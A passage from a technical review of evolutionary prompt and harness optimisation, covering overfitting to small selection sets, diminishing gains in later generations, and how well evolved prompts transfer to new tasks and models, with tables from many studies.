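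MIPROv2 better isolates how the number of tasks affects selection, because it chose from nearly the same 16 proposed instructions whether it had 16 tasks or 256. On TREC, the prompt it chose with 256 tasks gained 11.4 points on held-out tasks, and the one it chose with 16 gained 5.8. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, it returned prompts that were 1.6 points worse than the seed on average but appeared to be 5 points better. Ties are part of the problem with so few tasks. In three of the ten runs with 16 tasks, six to nine prompts tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the seed.

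When a developer starts with a good prompt, luck makes up a larger share of the measured gain, because there is less real improvement to find and just as much luck. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompt with 16 selection tasks, the measured gain was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

Hu and Tang's formula predicted how GEPA's overstatement would change with the size of the task set, but where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted amount. They suggest that this is because GEPA's population has already been selected on the same tasks. All their experiments used Qwen models and tasks with fixed answers. Agents' results vary more from one attempt to the next, so their scores would probably be overstated more for the same number of tasks.

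Other searches have shown smaller gaps in the same direction. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 selection tasks to evolve the prompts of an agent that writes researched answers. On 500 held-out tasks about different topics, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The improvement was smaller than on the selection tasks, which the paper attributes to choosing prompts based on a small sample with a noisy judge.

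Giummarra and colleagues compared the gains of their winning prompts with the gain that luck alone would produce. In one search, the winner gained 1.3 points on the selection set, well within the range expected from luck, and scored 0.8 points below the seed prompt on held-out tasks. In another, the winner gained 6.0 points, more than luck could easily produce, and kept 4.4 points of that gain on held-out tasks.

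### Overfitting tasks the proposer never reads

Agrawal and colleagues deliberately withhold the content of the selection tasks from GEPA's proposer, but the search can apparently still overfit them. *GEPA is Better Than You Think*, a practitioner's blog post, describes an example. The author evolved a prompt for Qwen 3 4B on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. Accuracy started at about 48% on both the selection set and the test set. After a few iterations, it had risen to almost 80% on the selection set but hadn't changed on the test set.

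Selecting prompts by their scores is enough to inflate the winner's score. Models are so sensitive to wording that any rewrite changes some of the solver's answers for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the prompt's advice. Suppose an added sentence happens to turn two wrong answers on the selection set into right ones and one right answer into a wrong one. The program keeps the sentence, builds the next rewrite on it, and again keeps whatever happens to suit the same tasks. After enough rounds, the wording fits those tasks closely, although the model that wrote it has never seen them. Natural selection similarly fits a species to its environment, although mutations arise without any information about that environment.

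GEPA may inflate the winning prompt's score further, because it can choose a prompt as a parent for leading on one selection task, even if that lead is due to chance.

The GPQA example is a single informal run, and the post doesn't give the number of questions or prompts, so it can't show how common such a large gap is. Hu and Tang's GEPA runs on Banking77 are better evidence of the same pattern. Their proposer didn't read the selection tasks either, and an apparent gain of 18.8 points corresponded to a real gain of only 1.2 points.

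A proposer that can read the selection tasks may also write advice that fits only those tasks or copy their answers into the prompt. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) used the same tasks for feedback and selection. Across 17 evolved prompts, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on those tasks and by 5.2 on test tasks. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the selection tasks, nine also improved on the test, and the other three each answered one fewer test question correctly. The gap between selection and test gains was much smaller than in the GPQA example, so whether the proposer can read the tasks doesn't by itself determine how badly a search overfits.

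### When the test set becomes a selection set

A held-out set gives an unbiased score for one prompt chosen in advance. If researchers score many prompts on it and report the best, the reported score again tends to be too high because of the winner's curse.

In a second experiment from the same blog post, the author evolved prompts for GPT-5-mini and tested seven of them on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. The best prompt solved 26 problems but averaged 23.4 over five repeated runs. The seven prompts' scores on the selection set and on the test were almost uncorrelated (0.16), but seven prompts and 30 problems are too few for that figure to mean much.

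Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied this kind of reporting with 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the evaluation questions, the winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference score for the whole shortlist of prompts, depending on the subject and the search method. In close cases, this could make a tuned prompt appear better than the default even when the reference score was equal to or slightly below the default's. Not all of the excess is luck, because the reference averages the shortlisted prompts with nearly equal weights, and a prompt that really was better than the others would also score above that average.

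A more direct way to judge a winner is to calculate how much the best of the prompts tried would gain by chance. Marchenko and Somov (2026) did this in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* for prompts meant to make a model equally reliable for different groups of people. On CivilComments, the solver decides whether an online comment is toxic, and comments are grouped by which of eight identities they mention. A prompt's score is its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments) in the group where it does worst.

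One experiment compared 36 prompts with a seed prompt, using Gemma 3 12B as the solver. Twenty-five were the final outputs of optimisers, including EvoPrompt and GEPA, and 11 were one-line edits that only made the seed stricter or more lenient. The best of the 36 raised the worst-group score by 1.9 points.

To find out how much the best prompt could gain by chance, Marchenko and Somov drew 4,000 new samples from the test comments, with replacement, and used the same samples for every prompt. In each sample, they calculated every prompt's gain over the seed and subtracted its gain on the original test set. This left noise around zero, as if no prompt were better than the seed. They then recorded the largest of the 36 values in each sample. It averaged 2.7 points, more than the 1.9 points the best real prompt had gained, and was at least 1.9 points in about three-quarters of the samples.

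Most of the prompts significantly shifted the solver's balance between missing toxic comments and flagging harmless ones. But none significantly raised balanced accuracy over the whole test set, so there seems to have been no general improvement for the worst-group score to measure.

Scoring prompts by their worst group makes the chance gain larger, for two reasons. Each group contains only part of the test set, so its score is noisier than the overall score. The worst group can also change from one sample to the next. On CivilComments, a prompt's worst group typically stayed the worst in fewer than half of the samples, so the chance errors in different prompts' scores came from different comments and were less likely to be shared. With balanced accuracy on the whole test set, the best of the same 36 prompts would gain only 0.8 points by chance.

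Some gains pass this test. On MultiNLI, where the solver decides whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts raised the score in the worst of ten genres by 3.8 points, compared with the 1.4 points expected from chance. Only 1.4% of the samples produced a gain that large. The number of groups affects what a study can detect. When Marchenko and Somov treated the MultiNLI test set as a single group, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts showed significant gains. When they divided the same examples at random into ten groups, typically none of the prompts showed a significant gain.

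Scoring a prompt by its worst group can also hide a real improvement. On comments in six languages, one GEPA prompt raised balanced accuracy for Amharic, the weakest language under the seed prompt, from 72.1% to 78.2%. German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the weakest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance.

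## Why do gains come early, and what happens in later generations?

A search that starts from a one-line prompt often makes much of its progress in the first generation, because the first rewrite can supply what the seed prompt left out. After that, most rewrites make the prompt worse, and further progress depends on finding the few that don't. Later generations may still bring large gains, bring none, or lower accuracy on other tasks, and the selection score tends to rise in all three cases.

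### Reading the curves of a run

Suppose a developer plots the current best prompt's selection score and held-out accuracy after each generation. The selection score nearly always goes up, because the program replaces a prompt only when a new one scores higher.

If held-out accuracy stays flat while the selection score rises, the search is probably picking prompts that got lucky or that fit quirks of the selection tasks, and the later generations waste rollouts. If held-out accuracy rises and then falls, the later changes are making the prompts worse, and a prompt from the middle of the run is better than the final one. If held-out accuracy and the selection score both keep rising, the search is still finding real improvements, even if the selection score rises faster.

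A curve can also be flat because gains and losses cancel out. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs on GSM8K with 64 selection tasks, 15 of the 27 prompts that the program accepted were less accurate on held-out tasks than the prompts they replaced.

The held-out curve is informative only if it shows the score of the prompt that the search would return at each point. Some published plots instead show the highest held-out score that any candidate has reached so far, which can never fall. The best selection score is similarly uninformative in a search that always keeps its top candidates. *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search, EvoOR-Agent, which evolves workflows that turn a planning problem described in words into a mathematical model and then into code. Because EvoOR-Agent carries its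 best workflows forward, its best selection score would hold steady or rise even if the workflows were getting worse at other problems.

### Why the first rewrite helps most

In some of their runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, including those the search rejected, on 600 held-out tasks. The table shows how often a rewrite was better than the prompt it was meant to replace, and the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

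| Proposer, solver and task | First generation: better | Average change | Later generations: better | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B for itself, TREC | 100% | +6.8 | 8% | −13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B for itself, TREC | 100% | +4.9 | 15% | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B for Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 75% | +10.0 | 9% | −11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B for itself, TREC | 100% | +25.9 | 7% | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B for itself, Banking77 | 100% | +14.0 | 20% | −1.0 |
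| Qwen2.5-1.5B for itself, Banking77 | 0% | −11.5 | 4% | −10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B for itself, GSM8K | 0% | −7.7 | 39% | −2.3 |

The first-generation figures come from only four to eight prompts per row, but the contrast on TREC is large. Depending on the setting, 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements. The smallest model's first rewrite made its prompts worse on both Banking77 and GSM8K.

The TREC seed, "Classify the question", has no rules for choosing between similar labels and no instructions on format. One of the prompts that Qwen3.5-4B evolved separates questions about individuals from questions about groups, explains what to do when a question asks for a specific novel or nickname, and tells the solver to output only the label. A first rewrite can add several such rules at once, but a later one has to add something still missing without damaging what already works.

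Hu and Tang's setup made that harder. The proposer had to write a whole new prompt of under 120 words after reading four failures, so it could often add a rule only by shortening or dropping others. Two prompts that GEPA evolved in the same study were 755 and 2,151 words long, so the low success rate of later rewrites may not apply to searches that let prompts grow.

Success rates would fall even if the proposer stayed equally good. Suppose each generation produces four prompts, all drawn independently from the same pool of possible prompts, and the search always keeps the best so far. Ignoring the seed, a prompt in generation $g$ has to beat the best of $4(g-1)$ earlier ones, and its chance of doing so is

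$$\frac{1}{4(g-1)+1}.$$

This rate is 20% in generation 2, about 3% in generation 10 and just over 1% in generation 20, with an average of about 4% over generations 2 to 20. Most of the measured rates are higher, perhaps because rewriting a good prompt works better than writing a new one from scratch. The search also may not always have kept its best prompt, which would make the current one easier to beat.

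The first generation's share of the final gain varied widely. It was 38% to 54% for the Qwen2.5 models on TREC, so later generations roughly doubled the gain. The share was 70% to 78% on TREC when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the prompts for the 1.5B solver, and 90% to 112% for Qwen3.5-4B on TREC and Banking77. A figure above 100% means the final prompt was worse than the winner of the first generation. Stronger proposers may use most of their relevant knowledge in the first rewrite and so have less to add later.

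### Later generations of prompt searches

Hu and Tang studied the later stage separately by restarting their search with Qwen3.5-4B from a prompt that an earlier run had produced. On TREC, only 5% of the rewrites were better than this prompt, and the average rewrite was 14 points worse. On Banking77, 45% were better, but only 5% by more than two points.

Twenty more generations still produced some gains when the selection set was large. With 256 selection tasks, held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 points on TREC and 1.8 on Banking77. With 16 tasks, selection scores rose by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on Banking77. These are averages of four runs, and the differences in held-out accuracy between the two set sizes could be due to chance.

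A search can stall because the proposer has stopped writing better prompts or because the program is rejecting them. In generations 11 to 20 of Hu and Tang's fully scored runs, the main problem was probably a shortage of clearly better prompts. Only 1.7% of rewrites beat the current prompt on the selection set. On held-out tasks, 16% beat it, but most of those leads were under 1.8 points, which is about one standard error of the held-out measurement. Only 2.3% of rewrites had a larger lead.

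When GEPA was run on TREC with 16 selection tasks, more than doubling the number of rollouts raised the gain on the selection set but not on held-out tasks. Zhou et al. and Melcer et al. also found that repeated rewriting soon stopped helping.

Noise could also make a prompt steadily worse. Hu and Tang analyse a simple case in which every rewrite lowers true accuracy by the same amount $d$ and the program draws new selection tasks in each generation. If $p$ is the probability that at least one rewrite appears to be an improvement, then accuracy falls on average by

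$$d \times p \text{ per generation},$$

and every accepted prompt looks like progress. For example, suppose there are four rewrites, each two points worse than the current prompt, and their measurements have independent errors of seven points. At least one rewrite will look better about 86% of the time, so accuracy will fall by about 1.7 points per generation. Reducing the error to 1.75 points, as 256 tasks would do if 16 gave an error of seven, only halves the decline, because such small losses are hard to detect.

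Most searches use the same selection tasks throughout, which may slow this decline because the current prompt's lucky score is hard to beat. Hu and Tang's first three runs on Banking77 with 16 tasks seemed to end in a real loss, but it wasn't statistically significant, and the eight pre-registered runs didn't reproduce it. Their experiments give good evidence that held-out accuracy can level off while the selection score climbs, but only weak evidence that held-out accuracy then falls.

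### From general procedures to recipes

In *RSI-Opt*, Lu, Sun and Lin (2026) report a held-out score that rose and then fell. They evolved the written policy of an agent that supervises the training of other neural networks. Up to 20 times in a training run, the agent checks how training is going and can rewrite the optimiser, the code that adjusts the network's weights. The policy consists of a prompt, a playbook of advice, a library of code and a timetable for decisions, so this search evolved much more than a system prompt.

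Claude Opus 5.5 was both the agent and the proposer, and wrote 20 new policies over five generations. The search scored each policy on three jobs: training an image classifier, a small language model and a generator of handwritten digits. The three held-out jobs were to train a different image classifier, a different language model and a classifier on data with some wrong labels. Each score below is an average over three jobs. It measures how far the results beat a standard training recipe, in standard deviations of that recipe's own results.

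| Policy | Jobs used in the search | Held-out machine-learning jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, before evolution | +10.48 | +8.71 |
| Best after generation 1 | +11.49 | +9.75 |
| Best after generation 3 | +13.91 | +7.51 |
| Final | +14.33 | +8.23 |

The policies' text changed in a way that fits these scores. The first generation mainly added general procedures, such as choosing an early change carefully, lowering the learning rate over time and checking what each part of the network does before changing how it is trained. Later policies contained more and more measured recipes for the three jobs in the search, and the playbook's table of past results grew from 6 runs to 18.

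The largest jump came from one such recipe. A proposer ran tests on a small stand-in network and suggested using the Muon optimiser for certain layers of the digit generator. In generation 3, the score on that job rose from about +9 to +19. A ten-point rise on one of three jobs adds about 3.3 points to the average, roughly as much as the training score's whole rise after generation 1.

The library's code was much more specialised than the policy as a whole. When Lu and colleagues ran its default optimiser unedited, with no agent to adapt it, it scored +9.71 on the search jobs and −21.80 on the held-out jobs. The proposer produced this specialised code even though its instructions called for transferable lessons and banned task names.

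The evidence for a decline in the held-out score is weaker. It comes from one evolutionary run, with three test runs per job. The final policy scores below the fixed prompt only because of the held-out image classifier, whose accuracy fell from 62.6% to 61.5%, no more than the variation between repeated runs. Because the standard recipe's results on that job vary so little, a drop of about 2.3 percentage points there would account for the whole fall from +9.75 to +7.51.

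The final policy also kept advice that helped other models. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, it raised the score on the held-out machine-learning jobs from +1.18 to +6.54, and with GPT-6.1 from −0.01 to +6.87. Much of the advice that helped the GPT models may have been redundant for Opus. The scores after generations 1 and 3 are for Opus only, so they don't show whether an earlier policy would have helped the GPT models more.

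### A gap is not a loss

A training score far above the held-out score doesn't show that the later generations did harm. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) evolved an agent's harness while keeping the model fixed. It used Claude Opus 4.8 on TerminalWorld, a set of command-line tasks, with 94 tasks for the search and 41 others for testing. The score on the subset of tasks that the search used for screening rose from 50.5% to 100%, but the final harness solved only 68.3% of the held-out tasks.

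The original harness had solved 25 of the held-out tasks (61.0%), and the search raised that to 28. Each task got only one attempt, so a difference of three could be chance. The original harness had also scored about ten points lower on the screening tasks than on the held-out ones. A gap between the two scores partly reflects how hard each set is, so it is weak evidence about a search unless the starting gap is also known.

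DarwinX grows several lines of descent, each aimed at a different kind of task, and can merge their edits. Four of these specialist harnesses solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the held-out tasks, and the merged harness solved 28. Two of the specialists were no better than the original, so following a single line might have produced no gain on the held-out tasks.

Zhang and colleagues take this as support for keeping a varied population, but the merged harness beat the best specialist by only one task. Merging evidently wasn't necessary for a large gain in another of their experiments, on web applications with GPT-5.5. The search tried merging repeatedly and reverted every merge, yet success on 1,260 held-out tasks rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, counting only successes that passed a check for cheating. The search used 300 artificial tasks covering the same ten applications as the held-out tasks.

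### Searches that kept improving

Held-out scores can rise throughout a run. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, Borthwick (2026) used the RoboPhD system to evolve complete Python programs that solve problems by calling one or more of nine language models. The benchmarks were DS-1000, which tests data-science programming (100 training problems and 900 held-out), and PaperFindingBench, which tests searches for scientific papers (66 training problems and 267 held-out).

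Borthwick measured two runs on each benchmark at five points: the seed program, the program from iteration 2, the leaders at iterations 6 and 11, and the final winner. The held-out score rose at every step in all four runs, which is good evidence that a small training set doesn't have to cause an early peak. But the average cost per problem also rose at every step, because the later programs used more of their budget. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from buying more or better model calls. A prompt for a fixed solver can do this only to a limited extent, for example by asking for longer answers.

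Several features of RoboPhD may discourage overfitting. Each iteration compares three programs on a fresh random batch of 14 or 20 problems. The system ranks programs by Elo rating, as in chess, so a program must win on several batches to stay in the lead. The proposer's instructions repeatedly define the goal as success on unseen problems and describe the visible batch as "a training signal, not the target". Borthwick didn't test these features separately.

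Even RoboPhD sometimes found its winner early. Its best DS-1000 program appeared at iteration 6 and came first in 15 of the 17 rounds it competed in.

*MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li et al., 2026) ran a much longer search, evolving programs that trade Bitcoin. Its most ambitious run evolved the signals used to predict prices and the rules for placing orders, and tried 743 programs over 334 generations. The search selected programs by their simulated profit on 2024 data, and the held-out test covered January to October 2025.

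The leading program's test profit rose from $47,000 at the start to $724,000 at the end. But around generation 61 the leader lost money on the test period, and a better program replaced it ten generations later. The final winner appeared only at generation 330, so stopping after the first burst of progress would have missed most of the gain.

Some of the extra profit came from trading about 15 times as much, but the strategy itself also improved. The test Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its variability, rose from 3.82 to 5.65, and bigger trades alone don't raise it.

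The final program made 39% as much profit in the test period as in the selection period, but selection caused only part of that drop. The starting program, which the search hadn't tuned to either period, made 57% as much, partly because the test period was shorter.

Over five MadEvolve runs, 40% of Gemini 3 Pro's changes improved on the parent's score, compared with 8% of GPT-5.2's. These rates are not directly comparable with Hu and Tang's 4% to 39%, because Kvasiuk and colleagues counted improvements on the selection score, and a parent was often not the best program so far. But the gap between the two models shows how much later progress can depend on which model writes the changes.

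### What separates the cases

| Search | What evolves | Searched on | Held-out tasks | Held-out results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang, Qwen3.5-4B | System prompt | 16 to 256 questions | Same kind | Nearly all of the gain in generation 1 |
| RSI-Opt | Prompt, playbook and code | 3 training jobs | Different models and data | Peak after generation 1 |
| DarwinX, TerminalWorld | Agent harness | 94 tasks | Same kind | From 25 to 28 of 41, start and end only |
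| RoboPhD | Whole program | 66 or 100 problems | Same kind | Rise at every checkpoint |
| MadEvolve, price signals and order rules | Whole program | One year of prices | The following year | Broad rise |

RoboPhD and RSI-Opt differ partly in what "held-out" means. RoboPhD's held-out problems came from the same benchmark as its training problems, whereas RSI-Opt's final policy had to work on different networks and data. A program could therefore become highly specialised for RoboPhD's benchmark and still improve on the held-out problems, and Borthwick doesn't claim that the evolved programs would work on other tasks.

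The number of tasks doesn't explain the results by itself, and their variety probably matters more. With RoboPhD, 66 problems were enough for steady gains. When Hu and Tang varied only the number of selection tasks, larger sets raised the final gain on TREC for the Qwen2.5 models but not for Qwen3.5-4B, which gained 37 to 39 points whether it had 16 tasks or 256. RSI-Opt had only three jobs, so a recipe for one of them could raise its average a great deal, whereas a trick that helps on one of 66 problems adds at most 1.5 points.

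Detailed feedback doesn't explain the difference between RSI-Opt and RoboPhD either, because both gave a strong proposer full records of earlier attempts and instructions to look for improvements that would generalise. Feedback may help explain why RoboPhD kept improving for longer than Hu and Tang's searches, whose much smaller proposers received four failures at a time.

The size of the search space could matter as much as any of these. RoboPhD's seed programs had 46 to 121 lines, while its submitted programs had 302 to 2,781 and included new stages for searching, checking and resolving disagreements between models. A system prompt can describe such steps, but it can't add a second model or a new tool. Once a prompt contains the missing facts, the right format and a sensible procedure, there may be little left for later generations to find. None of these studies evolved both a system prompt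 and a whole program on the same tasks, so this explanation is untested.

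## When do evolved prompts help on new tasks and other models?

An evolved prompt usually keeps most of its real gain on new questions similar to those used in the search. On related tasks and other models, it often keeps only part of that gain, and sometimes it does worse than the prompt it replaced. Researchers use the term "transfer" for a gain that persists on tasks or models the search did not use.

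Transfer can mean that a prompt helps on new items from the same source, on new datasets of the same kind, on different tasks or languages, or with a different model. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, the final RSI-Opt policy didn't help Claude Opus 5.5 on new training jobs, but it did help two GPT models.

### New items and new datasets

In *OmniHarness-RSI*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2026) evolved an agent harness that answers multiple-choice questions about videos with sound, and tested it separately on new items and new datasets. Qwen3.8-27B plans each answer, and smaller models process the video and audio. GPT-6.1-Sol, the proposer, rewrites the prompts, tool rules and code that connect these models.

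They split each of three benchmarks into a feedback set (about 40% of the questions), a selection set (10%) and a held-out set (50%). They then measured accuracy at three levels: on the questions the proposer had studied, on held-out questions from the same benchmark, and on the other benchmarks with no further changes. These are the results for the harness evolved on WorldSense:

| Level | Benchmark | Initial harness | Evolved harness | Gain |
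|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied questions | WorldSense | 57.78 | 65.03 | +7.25 |
| New items | WorldSense | 54.20 | 63.06 | +8.86 |
| New dataset | Daily-Omni | 74.08 | 81.75 | +7.67 |
| New dataset | OmniVideoBench | 42.17 | 54.27 | +12.10 |

The gain from the harness was as large on new items and new datasets as on the questions shown to the proposer, so the harness had not simply specialised in WorldSense. On Daily-Omni it nearly matched a harness evolved on that benchmark (82.21%), and on OmniVideoBench it beat the one evolved there (48.40%).

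The OmniVideoBench search may have done worse because it used fewer questions to decide which changes to keep. The reported percentages imply that it used 81, compared with 301 for WorldSense. But each benchmark seems to have had only one search, so luck could also explain the difference.

When Ma and colleagues evolved a simpler agent with a more general search method on Daily-Omni, accuracy rose by 2.8 points on the questions used for selection but fell by 4.1 points on the test questions. The study's three benchmarks all ask the same kind of question, and the solver used the same models throughout, so the study doesn't test transfer to other tasks or models.

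### One system prompt for many tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran SPRIG for 25 generations with each of its three solvers, and kept 40% of the questions in each of the 42 benchmarks for the final test. They compared the result with ProTeGi, an earlier method that rewrites an instruction after summarising its errors. ProTeGi wrote a separate task instruction for every benchmark. These are average scores over the three solvers:

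| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| No system prompt, simple task instruction | 52.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" as the system prompt | 59.7 |
| SPRIG system prompt | 62.9 |
| ProTeGi task instructions | 65.4 |
| SPRIG system prompt and ProTeGi task instructions | 67.1 |

SPRIG gained 10.6 points over a blank system prompt, but "Let's think step by step" gained 7.4 without any search. The 3.2-point difference is statistically significant. Scores improved most on mathematics and reasoning and least on knowledge questions, which makes sense because general advice can't supply a fact the model never learned.

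Those results are for new questions from familiar benchmarks. To test transfer to other languages, Zhang and colleagues applied the same English system prompts from SPRIG to five multilingual benchmarks that the search had not used, each covering more than ten languages. The prompts significantly improved scores on four. The exception was Belebele, a reading-comprehension test on which no method helped much. ProTeGi optimised new instructions for each benchmark, but they produced no significant gain on any of the five.

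This is good evidence that a general system prompt can work in languages the search never used. The tasks were less new, since one benchmark is a multilingual version of MMLU, which the search used. An average over languages can also hide losses, as with the GEPA prompt that improved toxicity detection in Amharic but made it worse in German.

### Learning from several tasks at once

SPRIG uses the same simple task instructions throughout its search. Choi, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning*, let the task instructions improve too, so that the system prompt has to work with a changing set of them. Their method, MetaSPO, looks for

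$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim T}\big[\, f(\mathrm{LLM}(s, u_T^{*}, q),\, a) \,\big].$$

Here $T$ is a task, $q$ is a question from it, and $a$ is the correct answer. The function $f$ scores the model's response, and $u_T^{*}$ is the best instruction for the task when the system prompt is $s$. The formula averages over tasks as well as questions, so a system prompt that helps on only one task scores poorly.

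An inner loop improves the instruction for each task while the system prompt stays fixed. An outer loop then collects mistakes from all the tasks, has the proposer write nine new system prompts and keeps the one with the best average score. The search repeats both loops three times. It keeps only one system prompt at a time, so it is simpler than GEPA or SPRIG.

The solver was Llama 3.2 3B and the proposer was GPT-4o mini. The search used four tasks from each of five domains, and the test used 14 other tasks from the same domains. Each test task had ten ordinary instructions that nobody had optimised. Choi and colleagues compared the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" with one evolved across all five domains and with separate ones evolved for each domain. The table shows average scores on the unseen tasks:

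| Domain | Helpful assistant | One prompt for all domains | One prompt per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 33.3 | 39.1 | 43.0 |
| Rating customer reviews | 37.4 | 64.9 | 62.7 |
| Reasoning | 42.8 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| Detecting harmful content | 25.0 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Answering from documents | 13.4 | 8.6 | 16.4 |
| All 14 tasks | 32.2 | 41.4 | 44.5 |

The prompt for all domains gained 9.2 points on average, but almost two-thirds of that came from the three review tasks, which were the least new of the unseen tasks. The search used Amazon reviews of office, beauty, game and baby products, and the test used Amazon reviews of electronics, pet supplies and sports goods. These are closer to new datasets of the same kind than to new tasks.

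The same prompt lowered scores on both tasks that involve answering from documents, from 15.1% to 9.5% on one and from 11.6% to 7.7% on the other. Those tasks count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. General advice to explain one's reasoning could make an answer too long to match, although Choi and colleagues didn't test this.

Evolved prompts helped more on new tasks that resembled the ones in the search. The correlation between similarity and improvement was 0.56 when similarity was measured by shared words, and 0.29 when it was measured with a language model's representation of the text. Using more search tasks also helped up to about six, but going from six to 20 brought no further improvement.

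MetaSPO also beat SPRIG, which scored 35.0 on the 14 tasks with one prompt for all domains and 37.0 with one per domain. However, Choi and colleagues ran SPRIG for only three generations, compared with 25 in the original study. (It still made far more calls to the solver than MetaSPO did.)

The difficulty of the tasks used in the search may also affect transfer. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) moved prompts between tasks in the same game environment. Prompts optimised for tasks with several stages transferred best, because they included advice on recovering from navigation mistakes and coordinating steps, which every task required. Prompts optimised for the simple task of opening a door transferred poorly. Prompts from the task of placing one object next to another helped on other tasks, but no other task's prompt raised success on that task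 above 15%. E-SPL's prompts from past AIME contests also helped on the harder problems in BeyondAIME.

### From one model to another

A developer may want to evolve a prompt on a cheap model and use it on an expensive one, or keep a prompt when a new model replaces the old. The natural comparison is with a prompt evolved directly on the new model. Let $A(s)$ be the new model's accuracy with prompt $s$. The share of the possible gain that survives the move is

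$$\frac{A(s_{\text{moved}}) - A(s_{\text{start}})}{A(s_{\text{native}}) - A(s_{\text{start}})},$$

where $s_{\text{start}}$ is the unoptimised prompt, $s_{\text{moved}}$ comes from a search on another model and $s_{\text{native}}$ comes from a search on this one.

| Method | Evolved on | Moved to | Start | Moved prompt | Native prompt | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 | 74% |
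| MetaSPO | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 102% |
| MetaSPO | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 68.3 | 73.2 | 67% |
| MetaSPO | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-4o mini | 77.2 | 78.3 | 79.6 | 46% |

Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3-8B gained 9.00 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 12.19 for prompts it evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The Qwen3-8B prompts also beat those that MIPROv2 and TextGrad had optimised directly on GPT-4.1 Mini.

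The moved prompts kept about 91% of the native gain on HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA, but about 31% on IFBench and the two mathematics benchmarks. HotpotQA alone rose by 27.67 points, about half of the total. Its seed prompt omitted the fact that a first search had already taken place, which is equally useful to any model.

SPRIG's system prompts lost more of their benefit when Zhang and colleagues moved them between the three solvers. A prompt raised the average score by about 10 points on the solver it was evolved for, but by only about 5.5 on another. "Let's think step by step" would have raised it by about 7, so a developer with a new model of similar size would have done slightly better with that phrase than with the evolved prompt.

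The worst case was the prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, which gained 13 points on that model but only about 1 on Mistral Nemo. It begins "Ask clarifying questions if the problem statement is ambiguous." Nobody answers such questions on the benchmark, so a model that asked one instead of solving the problem would get it wrong. Perhaps Qwen ignored the instruction and Mistral followed it, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

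They also tested the prompts on much larger models in the same families, such as Llama-3.1-70B. Neither the system prompts nor ProTeGi's task instructions made a significant difference alone, and using both added 1.6 points. One explanation is that larger models already break problems into steps unprompted. GEPA's prompts may have still helped on a stronger model because they described a particular system, giving the model information it wouldn't otherwise have.

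Other studies also disagree about how well prompts travel:

- In *EEVEE* (2026), prompts learned with Qwen3-4B raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average over four benchmarks from 39.75 to 54.10. More than half of the total gain came from HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.
- In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts from three other vision models raised Qwen3.5-4B to between 71.5% and 73.1% on questions about images. A TextGrad prompt optimised on Qwen3.5-4B scored 70.3%, and the study's own method reached 75.0% when it optimised on that model.
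- In *APO-DD* (2026), which sorts mixed-up chat messages into separate conversations, some prompts optimised for Qwen3.5-9B made Gemma-4-12B worse than the seed prompt did.

### A test on chess puzzles

Most of these studies move prompts between only a few models. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran 141 optimisations with eight models and six optimisers, with three runs for nearly every combination. They used 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half for the search and half for the test. The solver receives each position as text with a list of legal moves, and gets credit only if it finds every move of the solution.

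All the searches started from "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Gemini 3.5 Flash was the proposer for the optimisers that needed one. GEPA was the only optimiser that evolved a population, and three of the others also rewrote instructions. SIMBA, for example, compares successful and failed attempts and then adds rules or solved examples. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs:

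| Model | Seed | GEPA | Best optimiser | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.9 (SIMBA) | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 (GEPA) | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | 10.4 (GEPA) | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 12.3 (GEPA) | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | 16.3 (GEPA) | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 27.0 | 33.9 (SIMBA) | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | None above the seed | No |
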